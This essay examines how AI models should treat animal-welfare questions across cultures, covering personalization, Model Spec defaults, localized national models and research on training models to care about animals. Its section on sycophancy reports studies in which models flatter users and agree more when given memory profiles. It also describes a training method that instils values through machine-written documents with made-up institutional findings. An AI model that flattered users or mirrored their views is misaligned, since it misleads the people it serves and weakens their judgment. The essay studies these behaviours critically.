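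Defenders of deference can answer that a small, visible adjustment does little harm. If a model offers a user in Tel Aviv a roast chicken recipe and adds that pork would work too, a secular user loses nothing. The harm is greater when the user can't see the adjustment. If a user called Fatima asks for ten sausage recipes and the model leaves out pork because of her name, she won't know it did so and can't correct it if it guessed wrong. Many people would find it strange if a cooking assistant asked about their religion, but it could ask "Is there anything you don't eat?" and get the same information without requiring anyone to explain themselves.

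### When adapting turns into agreeing

A model that knows what a user believes can also use that knowledge to please them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the model conspicuously flattering. The company said it had begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that this had weakened the training signal that kept sycophancy in check (quoted in Willison, 2025). Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was already suspicious of ChatGPT's memory feature and thought it might have contributed.

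*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain et al., 2025) tested models with and without two weeks of conversations collected from 38 people. Memory profiles, which are short summaries of a user, produced the largest increases in excessive agreement, including 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the increase did not depend on information about the user, because Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when given invented conversations. Models reflected a user's viewpoint more only when they could infer it accurately.

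That last result suggests that better models may not solve the problem. More accurate guesses would reduce stereotyping, but they would also make it easier for a model to mirror the user. Similarly, Mundada and colleagues found that models covered fewer views when they were told users' beliefs.

Users are also poor judges of the harm. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, but rated its answers as better. A company that judged deference by customer satisfaction would therefore probably miss the harm. None of these studies was about animals, and the models are at least a year old. However, MANTA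 found that newer models also weaken their positions on animal welfare when users push back.

Deference need not extend to everything a model says. A user's keeping halal is a good reason for the model to change a recipe, but not to change what it says about animal pain. Moral verdicts fall in between. Under OpenAI's default of objectivity, the model may argue from a Muslim perspective if the user asks it to, but not merely because it has noticed that the user is Muslim. This distinction is sensible, though Shomik Jain and colleagues' results suggest that models don't consistently follow it.

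### What the user never gets to see

Personal answers can also leave out things people would have wanted to know. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling an AI tool to bring him only peer-reviewed research. His field then began publishing much of its best work as preprints and company reports, and for months the tool left these out. He noticed only because colleagues kept emailing him papers, since "the only symptom of a rule like that is an absence". This is one man's experience, and he had at least written the rule himself.

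A Muslim user's assistant might have saved the note "halal, no stunning". The note is useful if she asks for a butcher, but if she asks what her religion permits, it could lead the model to leave out the authorities who accept reversible stunning. She might have found their arguments interesting or even persuasive. People have a right to choose whom they listen to, but when they pick a mosque or a newspaper they know they are choosing, and she may not know that the note has narrowed the answer.

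According to KIberblick, OpenAI's standard is that users should never have to wonder whether they would have had a better answer without personalization, and that the model should fully and correctly answer questions about how it used context. Such answers help only users who think to ask. It would be safer for a model to apply stored preferences freely when helping with a task, and to set them aside when the user wants to know what is true or what other people think. It can do this without preaching, because a person who asks what Islam permits, for example, has asked for the range of opinion. OpenAI separately warns against turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

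### The animal's share of the cost

When a model defers to a user about what to eat, the user can't consent on the animal's behalf. This is the third-party objection to tolerance, applied to AI models. But deference doesn't always work against animals. A model that defers follows the values of Jains and vegans as faithfully as those of hunters, so it roughly maintains the existing demand for meat. That will not reassure someone who thinks this demand is far too high.

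The new Spec's rule on side effects offers animals little protection. According to 日本時事新聞, the model now needs explicit and specific permission before it causes side effects that harm others more than social norms allow. The newspaper's Japanese word for "others" usually means other people. Even if OpenAI meant to include animals, social norms in most countries allow nearly everything that happens on an ordinary farm, so the rule would rarely apply.

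A defender of deference can reply that the user decides what to cook, while the model still decides how to explain it well, and that including a quick way to kill the crab doesn't override anyone's values. This reply covers precautions that take little effort, but not the question of whether to eat the crab, which a deferential model leaves to the user.

### Case A: a beef curry in Gujarat

In Case A, a user in Gujarat asks for a beef curry recipe without mentioning religion. About nine in ten people in the state are Hindu, so the location suggests that the user is too, but the request is better evidence than the location.

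Guessing a user's religion does not help a model answer a request for a beef recipe. Suppose that 1,000 users in Gujarat include 890 Hindus, 100 Muslims and 10 others, and that 1% of the Hindus, 20% of the Muslims and 10% of the others ask for a beef recipe (these percentages are invented). About 9 Hindus, 20 Muslims and 1 other person would ask, so only 30% of those asking would be Hindu. If 5% of the Hindus asked, about two thirds of the requests would come from Hindus, but they would be Hindus who want a beef recipe.

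| Reply | Evidence that would justify it | What goes wrong without that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The developer has ruled out meat recipes, or the user says they plan to kill a cow illegally | The user loses a recipe that is legal with buffalo |
| Assume a religion and substitute paneer | The user has asked the model to replace beef whenever it comes up | A guess overrides an explicit request |
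| Give only the recipe | The location is unknown or unreliable, or the user says they are using buffalo | A visitor may break a law they have never heard of |
| Give the recipe with a brief note on which meat is legal | The product reliably places the user in Gujarat, or the user mentions shopping there | The user reads about a law that doesn't apply to them |

Refusing is the worst of these replies on the facts given. Giving someone a recipe doesn't involve slaughtering an animal, and a refusal would hold Muslims and Christians to a religious rule that isn't theirs. Substituting paneer is friendlier but makes the same mistake, and it breaks OpenAI's rule that inferred preferences never override explicit instructions. Even a saved note that the user is vegetarian would justify only a short question, since they may be cooking for someone else.

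The choice between the remaining two replies depends on how many users the note would help. If p is the share who don't know the law, B the benefit to each of them, and C the annoyance to each of the others, the note is worth including when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. If 5% don't know and the annoyance is 1 unit, the benefit has to exceed 19 units. The note is probably worth including, because an extra sentence is only a slight annoyance and Gujarat punishes people who buy or sell beef as well as those who slaughter cattle. It is more likely to help a user who seems to be a visitor, since most residents already know the law.

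So the model should give the recipe in full and add something like "Gujarat bans cow slaughter and the sale of beef, so use legally sold buffalo and simmer it for longer." It shouldn't bring up religion, because vigilantes have attacked Muslims over rumours about cattle, and a Muslim user could easily take a longer warning as an accusation. State laws change, so a model that can search should check the rule before stating it. It doesn't need to ask whether the user means beef or buffalo, because one recipe covers both. If the user also wants it to order the meat, it should ask, because a wrong guess could lead it to order illegal beef.

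The note protects only the user. It may move the demand from a cow to a buffalo, which presumably suffers just as much.

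## Should a model hold the same defaults everywhere?

Most people who ask a model about animals don't mention their religion or diet. A company that doesn't want its model to guess can give all of them the same default, but it then has to choose that default.

There are at least three possible defaults. Under balanced description, the model describes the facts, the laws and the main moral views without giving a verdict. Under a minimum rule, it condemns gratuitous cruelty, meaning suffering that people inflict for no serious purpose or could easily avoid, and stays neutral about everything else. Under active concern, it treats animal welfare as important in its own right and raises it even when nobody has asked.

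| Request | Balanced description | Minimum rule | Active concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it wrong to eat beef?" | Main views, no verdict | Main views, no verdict | Argues that the cow's suffering counts heavily against it |
| "How do I cook a live crab?" | A recipe, perhaps with a quick way to kill the crab as an option | A recipe with the quick method as a step | The same step, and perhaps a dish without crab |
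| "Is it all right to burn a cat for fun?" | Depends on whether the question counts as contested | No | No |
| "Plan a cheap menu for 200 guests" | A menu | A menu | A menu with less meat, or a remark about how cheap chickens live |

Any of these defaults could be the same in Hanoi and Manchester, so someone can favour a fixed default and still object strongly to the one a company has chosen.

### Balanced description in the Model Spec

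OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) makes balanced description the default for most moral questions. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally present laws, social norms and "varying cultural perspectives" without taking a stance. It should give the strongest arguments for each position, and allot space according to how widely people accept the position and how well the evidence supports it. OpenAI justifies this default by saying that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it", but concedes that the model may therefore stay neutral on things that some people consider morally wrong.

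OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental human rights violations. If someone asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the model should clearly say that these are wrong. Since OpenAI accepts some moral verdicts, it is fair to ask why the exception covers only people. One possible reason is that most governments have signed human rights treaties, while no comparable global treaty covers the treatment of animals.

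Another part of the rule calls for a straightforward answer where there is "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective". This may cover the worst cruelty to animals, since hardly anyone would defend burning a cat. But OpenAI's examples are whether tall people should be allowed to play sports and whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, and neither helps much with a question about foie gras.

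OpenAI applies its rule to animals in one example, where a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or get one from a breeder. In the answer OpenAI approves, adopting can save a life, reduce overpopulation and cost less, while a reputable breeder offers known traits and a health history. In the answer it rejects, adoption is "often considered the better choice" because many shelter animals face euthanasia and some commercial breeders put profit before welfare. OpenAI objects that an "overly moralistic tone" might alienate people who have valid reasons for going to a breeder.

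The rejected answer leaves out every reason to choose a breeder, which is a more serious fault than its tone. The approved answer is also incomplete, because it only hints that shelters kill dogs and never mentions puppy mills, which are probably among the strongest reasons to adopt. A better answer would give both sets of reasons and explain how to recognize a bad breeder, which would also help someone who has already decided to buy a puppy.

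TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, an article about an earlier version of the Spec, called it "either naive or disingenuous" to imply that important context can be separated from controversy. The dog example supports this criticism because the company has to decide whether to please readers who find a sentence about puppy mills useful or those who see it as a lecture.

OpenAI kept the default of objectivity when it revised the Spec in October 2026. Neither Constantin nor Newsroom America reports whether it also kept the dog example or the exact wording on moral questions. Mowshowitz found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but he regretted that OpenAI had cut material on kindness and loving humanity.

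### What other companies have published

Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, in September 2026. The 37-page draft is meant to guide the company's models from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026) quotes its guiding idea that "people matter more than AI". This ranks people above AI but does not settle what either owes animals. Microsoft opened the draft to public consultation, so farmers and animal advocates could comment.

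In 2025, Google's published approach to its Gemini app was closer to OpenAI's. Gemini was not supposed to judge the user's point of view, and it was supposed to give a range of views if a user asked for its opinion without sharing their own. This leaves it somewhat unclear whether Gemini should also have given a range of views to a user who had already said that they eat dog. OpenAI's default is firmer because it still applies when users share their opinions, unless they explicitly ask for a one-sided answer.

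All three companies give high priority in their policies to people's ability to decide for themselves. Where they have addressed contested moral questions in general, they tend to favour balanced descriptions of the different views.

### Where would a minimum rule stop?

Surveys show broad support for a minimum rule against hurting animals for no good reason, which most people in most countries object to. Refusing to call burning a cat wrong would not respect anyone's culture. The rule would also reassure people who worry about AI moralizing, because it would leave nearly all cooking, farming and religious practice alone.

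The rule is hard to apply because people can disagree about what counts as "gratuitous". Campaigners have reported that some dog meat traders beat dogs before killing them because they believe it improves the meat. Most outsiders would call this gratuitous, but the traders had a purpose. Their customers might agree, as most respondents in one Chinese survey accepted animal suffering for a good enough product. If any stated purpose excuses suffering, the rule would apply only to sadists, but if the company decides which purposes count, it is ranking values again, which a minimum rule was supposed to avoid.

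Asking about alternatives may work better than asking about purposes. Can the person get the same thing with less suffering, at little extra cost? For the crab, the answer is yes. For the dogs, it depends on whether beating really changes the taste, a factual question, so the model can say if there is no good evidence that it does. For the Xhosa bull, the answer is no, because the family needs to hear it bellow, so the model would stay neutral. Eggs are harder. A free-range egg tastes much like one from a caged hen but costs more, and whether the difference counts as "little" depends on the shopper's income. Most cruelty to animals is done to save money, and the rule would be vague about those cases, though it would be clear when the cruelty brings people no benefit.

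### Training a model to care about animals

A company could instruct a model to show active concern, but researchers have also tried to train models to have it. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 2,700 synthetic documents (from 2,500 to 5,400, depending on the experiment). They call this midtraining because it is meant to come between a model's initial training on text and its later training on conversations, although in some experiments they started with a model that could already converse.

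Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrote the documents as institutional reports and policy papers. The researchers gave it a template and drew the institution, the field and the style of reasoning at random from lists. The documents presented concern for animal welfare as something competent institutions practise because it gets better results, without ever stating that anyone should care about animals. Many also contained the claim that empathy for other species comes naturally to an AI that has learned to be a helpful and honest assistant. The idea is that a model trained on this claim often enough will show such empathy when it later acts as a helpful assistant. Documents that included the claim raised the model's scores noticeably more than welfare documents that didn't mention AI.

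Brazilek and Tidmarsh measured the result with ANIMA, a set of 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife and invented species. An AI judge grades each answer pass or fail on up to 13 criteria. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on questions paired with compassionate answers, then further trained both versions on ordinary conversations unrelated to animals.

| Ordinary examples added afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
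|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

Training on documents had a large advantage at first, but this disappeared after further training on 5,000 ordinary examples, far fewer than a commercial model receives. The paper's stated contributions include gains that survive later training, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The initial comparison was also uneven, because the model trained on documents had seen about 27 times as much relevant text.

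Some effects lasted longer. Even after further training, models trained on the animal documents showed more compassion toward humans than models trained on documents about urban density, although the animal documents never mentioned humans. The researchers found no significant change on tests of power-seeking, resistance to misuse or general ability.

Another problem is that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and marked the answers. When Grok and Claude models wrote documents from the same templates, scores were 37% and 38%, compared with 47% for Gemini's. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini may have written better training data, but a judge might also give higher marks to answers that resemble its own writing. Nobody has yet compared Gemini's marks with those of human experts.

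The criteria combine a minimum rule with active concern for animals. One gives a model credit for offering less harmful alternatives when people would give up little by choosing them, which most people would accept. Another requires the model not to suggest that some animals deserve less care because of their species or how people typically use them. Someone who thinks we owe more to dogs than to pigs would see a model that earned full marks on that criterion as partisan rather than compassionate.

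### How helpfulness training weakens the effect

The kind of later training makes a large difference. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) took a model already trained on the compassion documents, then trained one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness and another on 5,000 examples of programming. The starting model scored 60% on ANIMA's English questions. The helpfulness copy fell to 36%, while the programming copy scored 65%, which was not significantly different from the starting model. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, produced the same ordering with lower scores.

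Seawell and colleagues plausibly suggest that training for helpfulness covers the same kind of conversation as the compassion questions and so overwrites more of what the model learned. People also rarely ask an assistant to consider animals, and often don't welcome it when it does. But part of the drop may have little to do with animals. The helpfulness copy also did worse on general moral questions in English and scored half as much for acknowledging uncertainty. It may have learned to give shorter, more direct answers, which would contain fewer of the considerations the judge was looking for.

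The difference also appeared in other languages, although all the later training was in English. On questions in languages including Arabic, Hindi, Thai and Vietnamese, the helpfulness copy scored 23%, the starting model 39% and the programming copy 49%. A company could therefore weaken its model's concern for animals in Vietnamese through later training in English alone. The experiment doesn't show how much of that concern came from the compassion documents, because every copy was trained on them.

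### The case for active concern, and who gets to choose it

Brazilek and Tidmarsh argue that future AI systems will probably greatly affect the lives of farmed and wild animals, but that developers give little thought to animals when they train those systems. An AI that designs barns or plans land use will make many decisions that no user checks for their effect on animals, so if it considers animals only when asked, it usually won't consider them. Animals also can't switch to a competitor the way dissatisfied users can.

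The obvious worry about using the same defaults everywhere is that a small group would choose values for everyone. OpenAI opposes control of AI being "concentrated in the hands of a few". Brazilek and Tidmarsh belong to an organization founded to make AI more compassionate, and their funders include people and foundations with views about what AI should value. Few of the farmers, cooks and butchers who might use such a model had any say in its values.

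One way to test this method is to ask whether animal advocates would accept it from their opponents. A cattle association could commission 2,700 documents in which respected institutions find that efficient slaughter benefits everyone and that capable AI systems recognize this. Most animal advocates would call that propaganda, partly because the findings were made up. The compassion documents have the same weakness, since the researchers picked institutions at random and had a model write their supposed findings. Teaching a good value through false evidence is awkward for a company that also wants its model to be honest.

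The researchers published their data and models, and they warn that the technique could also instil undesirable values. They call on companies to disclose such training and to involve many stakeholders in choosing the values.

Defenders of active concern can reply that someone always chooses a model's defaults. A few people at OpenAI decided that the answer about puppy mills was too moralistic, and whoever selects the examples for helpfulness training may weaken a model's concern for animals without discussing it. The defenders are right that balanced description also involves a choice, but that doesn't make the two defaults equivalent. A model that gives a welfare argument on every suitable occasion is trying to change people's minds, while a user who reads a fair account of both sides can still reach a conclusion the company dislikes.

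### Could the public choose?

OpenAI has tried one way of sharing the choice of defaults. According to its *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed each person between 5 and 20 requests whose ideal answer might be a matter of opinion. Participants ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and researchers looked for places where the two rankings differed. They turned some of these differences into proposed changes to the Spec. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility.

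On average, people agreed with the Spec-based ranking about 80% of the time, and agreement was high on objectivity. The 80% figure is probably for pairs of answers, which would make it less impressive because guessing would give 50%. The ranking model was also trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the Spec.

The sample is a bigger problem for a dispute about animals. Participants had to be able to read English, and about a third of them lived in the United States. That leaves an average of roughly 37 people for each of the other 18 countries, too few to represent the range of opinion in India, let alone among Jains. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared. It left for later the cultural divides where "no single default will satisfy everyone", which are what make disputes about animals difficult.

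The way a company counts votes also matters. Suppose 60% of people most like a crab recipe with no comment, 30% prefer one that includes a quick way to kill the crab, and 10% want the model to refuse. The plain recipe wins on first choices. But suppose the company also asks which answers people could accept, and 85% accept the recipe with the quick method while 65% accept the plain one. The recipe with the quick method is then a better default for a model that everyone shares. OpenAI had participants rank answers, which doesn't show which answers each person would accept.

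A better sample would still contain only people. Public input can make a default more legitimate to the people who live with it, but if a practice benefits most people and harms animals, a fair vote will probably protect it.

### Does neutrality favour existing practice?

OpenAI accepts that silence can favour the status quo. In the 2025 Spec, it calls refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda". Whether balanced description also favours the status quo depends on what the user asks.

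A balanced answer can be quite disruptive when someone directly asks whether a practice is wrong. If the practice is eating beef, a person in a beef-eating town who has never heard a serious argument against it will get the strongest one, and a Jain will get the strongest defence of eating meat. Both will find this less comfortable than what their neighbours would say.

The rule about allotting space has the opposite effect. If a view gets space partly according to how many people accept it, the case against a popular practice gets less space until opinion changes. Approval of eating dog fell in South Korea between 2015 and 2022, and a model that followed opinion there would have given the defence of dog meat less and less space, even if the arguments had stayed the same. OpenAI also counts the strength of the evidence, which limits this effect on questions of fact but helps less with questions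 of value.

A practice can also be so familiar that nobody treats it as contested. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether it is okay to celebrate Independence Day. OpenAI approves an answer that begins "Absolutely!" and rejects one that brings up the nation's history and the work that remains. That is sensible, since the user wanted reassurance about a harmless party. But by the same reasoning, a model might say "Absolutely!" to someone who asks whether it's okay to serve turkey at Thanksgiving, and present both sides to someone who asks about dog stew. Although each answer looks reasonable by itself, together they treat one culture's meal as normal and another's as controversial.

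Most requests are not moral questions. Someone who asks for a chicken recipe gets one, and a model that behaves this way millions of times helps people carry on as they were. When a model helps with tasks, balanced description favours existing practice, as does nearly everything else that makes an assistant useful, including giving vegans vegan recipes. Critics are right that the effects aren't neutral. But a model that commented on every chicken recipe would annoy people so much that many would stop listening. A model can help some animals without commenting on anyone's morals, for example by suggesting a quick killing method or a better source of eggs.

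### Case B: is it wrong to eat dog?

In Case B, users writing in Korean, Vietnamese and English ask whether eating dog is wrong. A fixed default suits this case better than it suits most others, because all three users ask the same question and a model can infer little about them from their languages. Even the English speaker may come from a part of Nigeria where dog is a traditional dish.

OpenAI's 2025 Spec also has a root-level fairness rule, which requires the model to apply the same reasoning and standards across similar situations and not to favour people because of demographic details when helping users make decisions. A model that told Vietnamese speakers that eating dog meat was a matter of taste, but told English speakers that it was barbaric, would break that rule. It would also insult Vietnamese people while appearing to respect them.

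| Default | Answer in all three languages | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced description | The main views, with relevant laws and facts, and no verdict | A user who wanted advice may feel fobbed off |
| Minimum rule | The same, but it condemns beating a dog or killing it slowly when a quicker method is available | People disagree about which suffering is avoidable |
| Active concern | Killing an animal that can suffer needs a better reason than taste | To be consistent, it has to say the same about pork |

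Companies are most likely to go wrong by making one culture's attitudes to animals the default everywhere. Models have objected much more readily to eating dogs than to eating pigs, and a company that made this its global default would be holding everyone to a rule that suits people who keep dogs as pets and eat pork. A model may mention the view that living with dogs creates obligations to them, but it should present this as one view among several.

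Under balanced description with a minimum rule, the answer could be: "Some people think eating dogs is wrong because dogs can suffer, or because of the bond between dogs and people. Others see no moral difference between dogs and pigs, and conclude either that both are fine to eat or that neither is. On most views, how the dog lived and died matters, and beating a dog before slaughter is cruel whatever you think about eating dogs."

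The model can then add facts about particular places. South Korea bans the trade from February 2027, sellers in Vietnam still offer dog meat openly, and the United States banned the slaughter of dogs for food in 2018, with an exception for Native American religious ceremonies. The model can reasonably put the Korean law first for the Korean speaker, who is more likely to want it. It should name the country rather than write "your law", because this user may live in Los Angeles. Changing the order of the facts doesn't change the moral content of the answer.

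In the 2025 Spec, when a user insists that the model pick a side, the approved reply is to flip an imaginary coin. That would be a poor way to handle this question, because the model would tell about half of these users that what they eat is wrong and the other half that it is fine. It would do better to explain which considerations decide the matter. For example, someone who thinks causing suffering for the sake of taste is wrong has a reason to avoid both dog meat and most factory-farmed meat. If a user explicitly asks for the answer an animal rights advocate or a defender of dog meat would give, the model should give it in full, in whichever language the user asked.

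## Should a model be adapted to each country or region?

Putting South Korea's law first for a Korean speaker, as in Case B, is a very small regional customization. Many governments want more. OpenAI (2025) started OpenAI for Countries, which offers governments a ChatGPT for their citizens, "localized in their language and for their culture". Developers in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Malaysia have released their own models. The difficulty with animals is deciding whether "culture" should include a country's views on what people may do to a cow or a pig.

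### Law and opinion

Adapting a model to a country's laws is much easier than adapting it to its people's opinions. A law has a text, a start date and a territory where it applies, so anyone can look up whether Gujarat allows people to slaughter buffalo. It is harder to find out what Gujaratis think of a neighbour eating beef, because they disagree and pollsters have barely asked them.

Adapting a model to a country's law may mean telling users what the law is, refusing to help them break it, or leaving out things the model can't legally say. Animal laws mostly restrict what people do, so they rarely give a company a reason to change what its model says about right and wrong. For example, South Korea's ban on the dog meat trade doesn't stop anyone from arguing that eating dogs is acceptable.

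Adapting a model to local opinion would mean changing what it treats as normal or acceptable. A model that followed the surveys could tell Chileans that a pig's welfare matters a great deal and tell Pakistanis that it hardly matters. Both answers would reflect opinion in those countries, although pigs presumably feel much the same in each.

### How to build a regional version

| Method | How it works | Example | Main weakness |
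|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The company adds text to every conversation in a country | "Mention the cow slaughter ban if the user is buying beef in Gujarat" | The model may ignore the instruction or apply it too widely |
| Filter | A second model checks answers and blocks those that break local rules | Blocking pictures of beef for everyone in India | It can stop a bad answer but can't write a better one |
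| Further training | The company trains a finished model on local examples | Answers about food that local experts have corrected | The training may change answers on other subjects, and users can't see what changed |
| Separate national model | A local developer trains a new model or adapts someone else's | An Arabic model that follows Islamic rulings on meat | It may inherit habits from the model it started from |

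Companies can combine these methods. Albergotti (2026) reports in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI adapts to local markets by training its existing models further, because retraining them from scratch would cost too much.

Whoever writes a filter's scoring rules decides what counts as a good answer. *FanarGuard* (2025) describes a filter for Arabic models that scores how well answers fit Islamic teachings and Middle Eastern norms. An answer that dismisses those norms gets the lowest score. One that "balances conflicting values without clear deference to regional norms" gets a 3, less than one that shows cultural awareness and respect. A reply that fairly set out the arguments for and against slaughter without stunning could therefore get a lower score because it is balanced.

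### OpenAI's policy and the Estonian pilot

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) limits what a local version of ChatGPT may change. It can use local languages and accents, obey local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values", but localization "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. ChatGPT must also identify anything it has added.

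The first pilot is in Estonian schools. OpenAI (2025) agreed with Estonia's government to give secondary school students and teachers access to ChatGPT Edu, starting with the 10th and 11th grades. OpenAI has adapted it to Estonian curricula and teaching methods. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* reports that Estonian scientists helped develop it, and that the programme is meant to have students direct their own learning rather than have ChatGPT do the work. OpenAI is also studying, with the University of Tartu and Stanford, how AI affects learning among 20,000 students.

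None of this tests what happens when a country's values are in dispute. Suppose an Estonian student asks whether farming mink is wrong. Estonia's parliament voted in 2021 to ban fur farms from 2026. A localized model should mention the ban, but under OpenAI's policy it should not tell the student that fur farming is wrong because Estonia banned it.

The policy does not allow localization to override the default of objectivity, so ChatGPT in Seoul should not say that eating dog is wrong merely because most Koreans now think so. The policy's wording about facts would not by itself rule out such a local moral verdict.

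The policy still leaves room for smaller changes that matter to animals. OpenAI could treat the step of killing a crab before boiling it as a matter of recipe style, and include it by default in Britain but not in countries where fewer cooks expect it. More crabs would then be boiled alive in those countries, even though ChatGPT would give the same facts about crabs everywhere. The 2025 Model Spec also doesn't specify whose acceptance counts when the model gives popular views more space. If the model counted only people in the user's country, the case for eating beef would get less space in India than in Brazil. That would probably violate the spirit of the localization policy, but the policy should address it directly.

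These limits are also weaker outside OpenAI's own consumer products. Albergotti reports that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. One person who worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. The ordinary ChatGPT would remain available there and would show a notice when Emirati law restricted an answer.

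OpenAI's rules against persecution, mass surveillance and manipulation cover every deployment, but outside developers can override the requirement that its models be objective. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know about this instruction. A ministry of agriculture could presumably use the same kind of instruction to build an assistant that always defends the country's cattle industry.

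OpenAI is still adding partnerships with countries. In November 2026 it announced one with Chile to support AI in public administration, train civil servants and help startups. None of those aims requires a model to adopt Chilean views about animals.

### National and religious models

The makers of national models are often more willing than OpenAI to promise particular values. HUMAIN (2025), owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched an Arabic chat app with the model ALLAM 34B and advertised it as fluent in Islamic "Culture, Values and Heritage". More than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators helped refine the model, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM*. Tareq Amin, HUMAIN's chief executive, wants an Arab coalition to build models that "reflect our culture and values", according to Arab News' *Tech company Humain to launch Allam,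 first Saudi-developed Arabic AI model*.

Zetrix AI launched NurAI in Malaysia in August 2025 as a model that follows Islamic law. Malaysia's deputy prime minister, Ahmad Zahid Hamidi, presented it as a way to correct errors about Islamic rulings in AI content on Western platforms, according to Bernama's *Malaysia Launches NurAI, World's First Shariah-Compliant LLM Application* (2025). A board of Islamic legal scholars guides the model, and Zetrix is working with religious bodies in several countries on standards for such systems, according to Zetrix's *Malaysia Builds the World’s First Shariah-Aligned AI*.

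NurAI could affect animals most through the organizations that certify meat. The Star's *Zetrix AI launches NurAI chatbot* (2025) describes plans to sell it to halal certification bodies after an initial consumer app. Certifiers influence how slaughterhouses kill animals, so a model's interpretation of a ruling on stunning could matter more in their work than in thousands of private conversations.

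A national model is adapted for one country, but some of its habits can come from a model built in another. The Malaysian company Zetrix built NurAI on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with help from Chinese researchers, according to Salaam Gateway's *Malaysia's Zetrix AI launches first Shariah-aligned large language model*. On questions that Zetrix's religious guidance doesn't cover, NurAI may still answer much as DeepSeek's model would.

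Developers in Qatar have partly separated religious rules from general conversation. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) describes a general Arabic model alongside a specialized Islamic system with several components, including one for jurisprudence. This design seems sensible for questions about meat, because a user can ask for a religious ruling without getting an Islamic perspective on everything else.

Sarvam AI, which India's government chose in 2025 to build a national model, has mostly promoted its command of Indian languages rather than a religious outlook. Independent programmers have built Hindu chatbots, including several in 2023 that answered questions using the *Bhagavad Gita*, a Hindu scripture. Journalists at Rest of World found that some of these gave answers condoning killing when duty required it. The *Gita* is set on a battlefield, where the god Krishna urges a reluctant warrior to fight.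 Hindus interpret this passage in many ways, but the chatbots had probably turned it into general advice.

*Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) offers a better test of whether regional models do what their makers promise. Three people scored each model's answer to each of 1,623 Arabic prompts for cultural appropriateness. Google's Gemini averaged 3.84 and Fanar 2.0 averaged 3.83, which the researchers treat as a tie. GPT-5 averaged 3.55, ahead of two regional models, a small version of ALLaM (3.47) and Jais (3.06). HUMAIN's app uses a much larger version of ALLaM, so this score is weak evidence about that product.

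Evaluators cited secular or Western framing as a reason for 28% of Gemini's low scores and 33% of GPT-5's, but only 6% of Fanar's. They cited errors, including misquoted verses and invented sayings of Muhammad, as a reason for 29% of Fanar's low scores. On prompts about vice and prohibited things, where Islamic rulings often conflict with liberal norms, Fanar scored 3.77 and GPT-5 scored 2.49. Fanar might therefore give a Muslim asking about slaughter an answer that fits their values, but they might still need to check the quotation that supports it.

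Gemini earned its highest marks when it adopted an Islamic perspective in depth. This suggests that users may not need a separate national model if a global one can take that perspective when asked. The scores are limited evidence, though, because an Arab Christian who wanted a pork recipe might have marked the same answers differently.

### What platforms did before

Social media companies had to deal with national differences long before chatbots did. In 2012, Twitter introduced a tool for hiding posts only in countries whose laws required it. But for animals, the large platforms have mostly relied on worldwide rules with exceptions for customary practices. YouTube prohibits videos of people maliciously making animals suffer outside "traditional or standard purposes", such as hunting and preparing food. Meta's rules against promoting harm to animals on Facebook and Instagram have made exceptions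 for practices including religious sacrifice, fishing and bullfighting.

Rules like these let a platform accommodate a Spanish bullfight and a halal slaughterhouse without applying different moral standards in each country. But they favour whatever people already do. A traditional method of killing can be needlessly cruel, and nearly everything done on a factory farm is standard practice.

Regional opinion has influenced what platforms sell. Amazon removed foie gras from its British site in 2013 after a campaign by animal advocates, although selling it was legal in Britain. A shop can respond to its customers this way without claiming to be neutral. Adapting to regional opinion is more awkward for an AI model that people ask for moral advice, because the model writes the answer itself and users may assume that people elsewhere get the same one.

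### Why adapt a model at all?

The strongest democratic argument for customization is that elected legislators have a better claim to settle public rules than a technology company does. Flemish voters, for example, elected the parliament that required animals to be stunned before slaughter. If the model ignored that decision, the company would be putting the judgment of the unelected people who wrote its Model Spec above that of the voters.

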